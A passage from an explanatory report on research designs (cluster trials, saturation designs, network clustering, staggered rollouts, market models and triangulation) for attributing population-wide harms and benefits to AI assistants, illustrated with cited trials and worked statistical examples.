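However, many students already use free chatbots, which dilutes the estimate, just as AI use in control groups does in trials. Comparing students who accept the offer with those who don't would give a larger difference, but keen students may be more likely to accept, so the difference could partly reflect their motivation.

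Such offers often replace a free assistant with a better one, and may come with lessons in how to use it. If exam results improve, the cause could be the better model, the lessons or extra attention from teachers. If results stay the same, students may still be learning less from homework that the assistant helps them finish. To find out, researchers would need exams taken without AI and a comparison group that the programme had not yet reached.

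## Which study designs can attribute a society-wide effect to AI assistants

If officials drew lots to decide which schools joined a programme like Estonia's, researchers could measure the effect of AI on a whole school without having to argue that the schools were comparable to begin with. Several designs build on this idea, and which one suits a particular harm depends on how far that harm spreads.

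### Randomizing whole schools or towns

In a cluster-randomized trial, the difference between treated and untreated groups is the population effect for groups of that kind, provided that effects don't spread between groups.

The price is precision. Students at one school share teachers, neighbourhoods and friends, so their answers resemble each other, and each extra student adds less information than the last. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-school correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between schools. With m students per school and N in total,

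effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If each school has 500 students and the correlation between students in the same school is 0.02, clustering reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. A trial that randomizes 100 such schools, with 50,000 students in total, therefore provides about as much statistical information as 4,550 unrelated students would. It could reliably detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, whereas a trial that randomized the same students individually could detect an effect of 0.025.

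Surveying more students in each school hardly helps. At this correlation, a school of any size provides at most as much information as 50 unrelated students (1 divided by 0.02). Surveying 100 students per school instead of 500 cuts the number of interviews by four fifths and keeps almost three quarters of the information. Adding schools helps much more, but detecting an effect of 0.06, the same size as that of leaving Facebook in 2020, would take about 190 schools. If only a third of the students complied, the rate among other household members in the Indonesian trial, the measured effect would shrink to about a third and the trial would need roughly nine times as many schools.

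Groups of very different sizes reduce precision further. In a formula from Imbens, the variance grows with the sum of the groups' squared population shares. For 100 equal towns, the sum is 0.01. Adding a city that holds half of the combined population raises the sum to about 0.25, which makes the trial about as imprecise as one with four equal towns. Researchers can instead weight every town equally, but then they estimate the effect for the average town rather than the average person.

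Whole-school trials suit harms that spread between people who see each other, such as loneliness or a habit of copying homework from a chatbot. They don't suit job losses, because students from schools with and without the chatbot later compete for the same jobs.

Some trials of AI tutoring already randomize groups. Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam taken without it. This estimate includes any effect that classmates had on each other. It doesn't capture what would happen if every school used chatbots. Teachers might then rewrite lessons, and universities might change their entrance exams.

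### Varying the share of people who get it

A cluster trial measures the total effect on a group but doesn't show how much of it comes from other people's use. A randomized saturation design can separate the effect of a person's own use from the effect of other people's use. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) describes how researchers first randomly choose what share of each group to treat, then randomly choose whom to treat within the group. The French trial of job counselling did this with five different shares.

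Suppose researchers used this design in many copies of the made-up town. Non-users would score 69 where 25% of residents used the technology and 67 where 75% did. If the decline is linear, non-users' scores would fall by 4 points as use rose from 0% to 100%. Users score 1 point less than non-users in the same town, so the population effect is −5 points. Researchers would not need to assume linearity if they treated some towns at 0% and others at 100%.

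The design still assumes that treating one group does not affect the others. The usual analysis also assumes that only the number of treated neighbours matters, not who they are. This second assumption is doubtful for AI in a school, where one teacher who uses it to mark essays may affect more students than ten classmates who use it for homework.

Assigning groups to several different treatment shares also leaves few groups at each share. Liu and colleagues therefore test for spillovers by reshuffling the shares among the groups and checking how often chance alone would give a difference as large as the observed one. With two groups at 60% and two at 20%, there are only six ways to assign the shares, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. With eight groups at each share, there are 12,870 ways. They applied their tests to an experiment in Malawi that offered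 cash transfers to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas, and found no significant sign of spillovers on the girls who got no offer.

### An economy-wide effect measured in Kenya

The best evidence that researchers can measure effects on a whole economy also comes from cash transfers. In a trial that Egger and colleagues published in 2022, a charity gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly selected which of 653 villages took part. They also randomised whether a third or two thirds of the villages in each wider area took part, so some untreated villages had many more treated neighbours than others.

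At its peak, the money given to households amounted to more than 15% of the local economy. Recipients bought from local businesses, so households that received nothing also spent more. Prices hardly rose. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar given increased local economic activity by about $2.50. An individually randomized trial would have missed part of this gain.

The trial worked because the spending stayed local, the payments were large, and the untreated villages had no other source of similar payments. It was also expensive, with more than $10 million in transfers, not counting the surveys. An AI assistant costs far less to provide, but most of the control villages would already have access to one. Programmers also compete with programmers in other towns, so treating two thirds of the towns in a county would barely affect the market for their work. The design could work for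 AI in local services, such as taxis, small shops or care homes.

### A hospital trial that looked for spillovers

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of the saturation design at a public hospital in China. They randomly assigned 117 of 179 doctors to an exposed group. Half the patients who booked online with these doctors got a link to a medical chatbot before their appointment. Nobody who booked with the remaining 62 doctors got the link.

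The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but in 94.5% of cases it recommended tests without a warning. Offering the chatbot to patients reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

To look for spillovers, Chen and colleagues compared patients who did not have the link across the two groups of doctors. If doctors had learned from patients who arrived with the chatbot's advice, they might have prescribed less to everyone. The researchers found no such change, and the exposed doctors' treatment returned to normal as soon as the trial ended.

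However, the doctors saw few chatbot users to learn from. Only 17% of the patients who got the link used it, and about a third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking, so roughly one patient in 18 had used the chatbot before arriving. Suppose the prescribing rate for patients who hadn't used the chatbot would fall by 10 percentage points if nearly everyone else had, and that the fall is proportional to the share of users. At one in 18, the rate would fall by about 0.6 points. With about 6,000 visits in each group, the trial could at best reliably detect a change of 1.7 points. The null result is good evidence against large spillovers from light use, as Chen and colleagues present it, but it provides little evidence about a hospital where every patient has consulted an AI.

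A population effect would also include changes in waiting times. If all patients asked for more tests, everyone at the hospital would wait longer for the scanner, including patients of the unexposed doctors. Researchers would have to randomize whole hospitals to measure this delay.

### Drawing groups on a friendship network

Users of a social platform aren't already divided into groups, as students are into schools, so researchers have to define the groups themselves. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Their software clustered people who often interacted through shares, comments or messages, discouraged clusters from growing too large, and split off the least connected members of any that still did. This divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters.

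Kuaishou then tested one set of changes, meant to encourage people to share videos, in two simultaneous experiments. Sharing rose by 7.8% when it randomized individual users and by 26.6% when it randomized clusters. People who receive a video often send one back, and in the user-level experiment about half of the shared videos went between the treatment and control groups.

Even the larger figure may be too small. Only 44.7% of shares on the platform stay within a cluster, and the experiments covered just 2% of users, so treated users sent many of their videos to people outside the experiment, who had the old version and less reason to reply. Larger clusters would contain more of the sharing, but there would be fewer of them. Imbens points out that the best cluster size depends on how strong the spillovers are, which researchers usually don't know before the experiment.

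Outcomes that change slowly are harder to measure this way. After 28 days of the cluster experiment, the estimated gain in the share of users who kept coming back was 0.169%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.317% to 0.655%. Min and colleagues then adjusted for how users had behaved before the experiment, which made the interval four times narrower, from 0.001% to 0.244%. A company can make this adjustment because it has logs of past clicks, but it has no such record of its users' loneliness.

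AI companies rarely know who their users' friends are, but they could sometimes treat one group and measure another. Imbens calls this a bipartite experiment and gives the example of installing pollution controls at some power plants and studying the health of people nearby. Researchers could likewise give an AI writing tool to randomly chosen local newspapers and survey their readers, most of whom would never use the tool. This is one of the few practical ways to measure harm to non-users, as long as each reader mainly reads one or two of the newspapers.

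### Rolling AI out in random order

Schools and companies are more willing to take part in a trial if the control group eventually gets the technology. In a staggered rollout, researchers randomly choose the order in which groups get it, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, used this approach with 55 classes and about 7,200 students. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. The researchers randomly assigned each class to start using the tools at once or at least one term later. They compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years, and included only supervised exams taken without AI.

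The AI tools raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations when each student counted equally (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 when each class did. The interval is wide for a trial of 4,768 students. It would have been about 0.11 wide instead of 0.53 if Li and colleagues had randomized students individually. They also dropped ten course runs whose exams were not secure against AI, a sensible rule that they adopted only after the trial had begun.

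The trial measures what a well-designed tool adds when chatbots are already available. Students in the waiting classes could still use ChatGPT on their own, and the researchers required teachers to offer something beyond that. The estimate therefore isn't the population effect of AI on students, although it includes any help that classmates gave each other.

A delay of one term also limits which harms the experiment can detect. Suppose AI lowers some skill by 0.02 standard deviations for each term of use. After eight terms the first group has lost 0.16, but a group that started one term later has lost 0.14, so the difference is still 0.02. A longer delay would make the difference larger, but every teacher in the control group introduced the AI tools the next time they taught.

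Staggered rollouts cost little because the organization was going to buy the technology anyway. They suit harms that appear quickly and stay within the group receiving it, but not effects on hiring, because employers may stop recruiting before they receive the technology.

### Combining trials with market data

Because no country can randomize its national labour market, economists put estimates from trials into a model of how prices, wages and hiring respond. To predict how many people the customer-support team would need, for example, they have to know whether faster support leads customers to raise more issues. They might learn this from how demand changed after earlier improvements in service.

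These models usually allow for one kind of spillover. Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, study what happens when there are two, one between neighbours or friends and one through the whole market. They start from the marginal policy effect, which is the total change in everyone's outcomes, including the user's own, when one more person gets the treatment:

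marginal policy effect = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[ Yⱼ(Zᵢ = 1) − Yⱼ(Zᵢ = 0) ],

where E is the average over the ways in which chance could have treated everyone else. In the made-up town of 10,000, one more user loses 1 point and costs the residents 0.0004 points each, or 4 points in total, so the marginal policy effect is −5.

Park and Yang show that in a large population, the population effect splits into a direct part, a local part and a market-wide part. A researcher who models only friends can still estimate the local part correctly when a market-wide effect exists, and one who models only the market can estimate the market-wide part correctly when a local effect exists. Separate studies can therefore be combined to estimate a population effect. But estimating the market-wide part requires an extra source of variation, such as the small random price changes that Munro and colleagues use.

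The marginal effect also describes only the current level of use. If a local newspaper closes once half its readers switch to chatbots, it will already be gone in a town where 95% have switched, so one more chatbot user there does no further harm. Measuring the marginal effect in that town would miss the loss of the newspaper, but comparing the town with one without chatbots would reveal it.

Models are cheap, and they are often the only option for studying national job markets, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, two models of how Chinese imports affected US jobs reached opposite conclusions about the same events.

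### When ideas become more alike

Researchers can measure variety only by comparing stories with each other. A trial that scores each person's story separately may therefore show that AI helps everyone, even if the stories as a group become less varied.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and gave some of the writers ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports a similar loss of variety when people used ChatGPT to come up with ideas.

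A newer experiment found no such loss. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 students at a US college read about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. In each session, one of two computer rooms, picked at random, allowed AI. Essays from the AI rooms scored 0.34 standard deviations higher for quality and were no more alike than essays from the other rooms.

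The task may explain the difference, because an essay on the main barriers to carbon capture leaves less room for variety than a story does. The students also used AI differently. In the AI rooms, 56% asked it to explain concepts and only 29% asked it to draft text.

Similarity is measured between pairs of essays, so AI's effect on it is hard to detect when only some students use AI. If 29% of students have AI draft their text, both essays are AI-drafted in only about 8% of pairs (0.29 × 0.29). At 90% use, the figure would be 81%. Contractor and Reyes's experiment also had three topics with two questions on each, so only about 35 students answered any one question. Its null result therefore doesn't rule out a loss of variety when nearly everyone drafts with AI.

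Researchers can measure much of AI's effect on how alike people's writing is without treating a whole town, which is unusual for a harm to a group. They can have 500 people write alone with AI and 500 without, then compare how alike the texts are within each group. But this leaves out how writers react to each other outside a trial. A novelist who notices that plots have become alike has a reason to write something different, while a student who grows up reading similar texts may write like them even without AI. To measure those reactions, researchers would have to study whole schools or writing communities for years.

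### Populations that include AI agents

On many platforms, some accounts that look like people are AI agents. These agents also respond to changes, so averaging over all accounts no longer gives the average response of people.

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) reports a simulation of a dating site with 100 humans and 100 bots, all played by a language model. The site showed some accounts a success story about a couple who had met there. Engagement, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, rose by 0.505 among the humans and fell by 0.418 among the bots. The average over all accounts rose by only 0.043, so a standard analysis would have found almost no effect.

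Researchers don't need to know which accounts are bots to separate the effects. They need a probability for each account, which detection software can estimate. Leaving aside how accounts influence each other, suppose engagement rises by 0.32 in a group that is 80% human and falls by 0.23 in a group that is 20% human. Writing h for the effect on humans and b for the effect on bots,

0.8h + 0.2b = 0.32 and 0.2h + 0.8b = −0.23.

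The solution is h ≈ 0.50 and b ≈ −0.41. Overman and colleagues' full method also tracks how activity spreads from one round to the next, and its estimate was within about 0.04 of the true effect on humans.

The probabilities have to be right on average. If the two groups were really 60% and 40% human, the same software would report an effect on humans of about 0.20 instead of 0.50. The simulation also made the problem severe by design, because its prompts described the bots as cynical and put off by positive posts. Nobody has yet shown that real bots and people respond in such opposite ways. The method would be most useful for studying politics or mood on social media, where a platform might otherwise mistake a change in bot activity for a change in public opinion.

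### What AI would do, and what it has already done

A trial estimates what happens to people who get AI, but courts, regulators and parents often ask how much of something that has already happened was due to AI. Even a perfect trial may not answer this question, which Felton calls causal attribution and illustrates with a surgical trial.

Suppose an operation raises patients' survival rate from 50% to 70%. Alice had the operation and survived, and her family wants to know whether it saved her. If the operation never kills anyone, it saved 20 out of every 70 survivors, so the probability that it saved Alice is 29%. But if it kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, it must save more than 20 in 100 to produce the same survival rates, and the probability that it saved Alice could be as high as 71%.

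Researchers can get a single answer by assuming that the treatment never works in the opposite direction. Felton considers this assumption far too strong for social media and mental health, since it would mean that social media never improved anyone's mental health. It is just as hard to believe for AI assistants, which comfort some lonely people even if they isolate others.

A trial also can't show by itself how much of a national trend chatbots caused. Suppose loneliness has risen by 0.20 standard deviations since 2022, and a trial in 2026 finds that using a chatbot makes people 0.10 standard deviations lonelier. This would not mean that chatbots caused half the rise, because not everyone used them, those who did used several generations of models, and the trial leaves out spillovers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a claim about a platform's past effect has to assume that the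 effect had the same size and direction from the first user until the experiment.

Attribution still matters for policy. Felton argues that if researchers can rule out the other likely causes of a trend, we have more reason to expect that a large intervention would work. But a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor doesn't need to know what caused the last four years of exam results, and it can get its answer much sooner from a trial.

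### Triangulation, and the risk of choosing the evidence

Every design makes assumptions that may fail. Felton and Bak-Coleman et al. therefore both recommend triangulation, combining studies whose assumptions differ. Students might ignore the rules of a school trial, and a recession in one country might distort a comparison between countries. If both studies show the same harm, neither problem is likely to explain it. Climate scientists and public health researchers work this way because they can't run trials on a planet or an epidemic.

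The usual model for triangulation is the research on smoking. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that a hidden trait could not explain smokers' roughly ninefold risk of lung cancer, because the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Most estimated effects of AI on well-being are about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, which is small enough for ordinary differences between groups to produce. Triangulation is therefore likely to be less conclusive for AI than it was for cigarettes.

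It also gives researchers more freedom to choose their evidence. If ten independent studies test for a harm that doesn't exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to find it at the usual 5% threshold. If one does, someone convinced of the harm can cite that study and attribute the nine null results to spillovers, while someone convinced there is no harm can cite the nine, even if they all studied single users for two weeks. Felton warns against adding up studies that share a flaw, but doesn't specify exactly how to combine the rest.

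Making predictions in advance would reduce this freedom. Suppose researchers believe that other people's use of chatbots makes students lonelier. Before a saturation trial, they could predict how much lonelier non-users will be in schools where most students use chatbots than in schools where few do. If the trial is big enough to detect that difference and finds none, they can no longer use spillovers to explain away the null results of individual trials. Triangulation with such predictions is better than relying on individual trials alone, which is also a choice of evidence and leaves out most harms to non-users.

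The table shows which harms each design suits. None of them works well for a political lean that all the main assistants share.

| Design | Loneliness and social habits | Jobs and hiring | Political opinion | Rare psychiatric harm | Variety of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole schools or towns | Good, if most friends belong to the same group | Local job markets only | Local news and elections | Too few cases | Good |
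| Varying the share treated | Good, and separates own use from other people's | Good for local markets, as in Kenya | Local news and elections | Too few cases | Good, and shows how similarity grows with use |
| Clusters on a network | Good, if the company knows who is connected | Poor, because rivals are rarely friends | Shared posts, but not national news | Possible for a large provider with access to health records | Good within online communities |
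| Rollout in random order | Short-term effects only | Poor, because employers plan ahead | Short-term effects only | Possible in a national rollout with health registries | Short-term effects only |
| Trial plus a market model | Poor | Often the only option for national markets | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Methods from drug safety | Poor | Poor | Poor | Best available | Poor |
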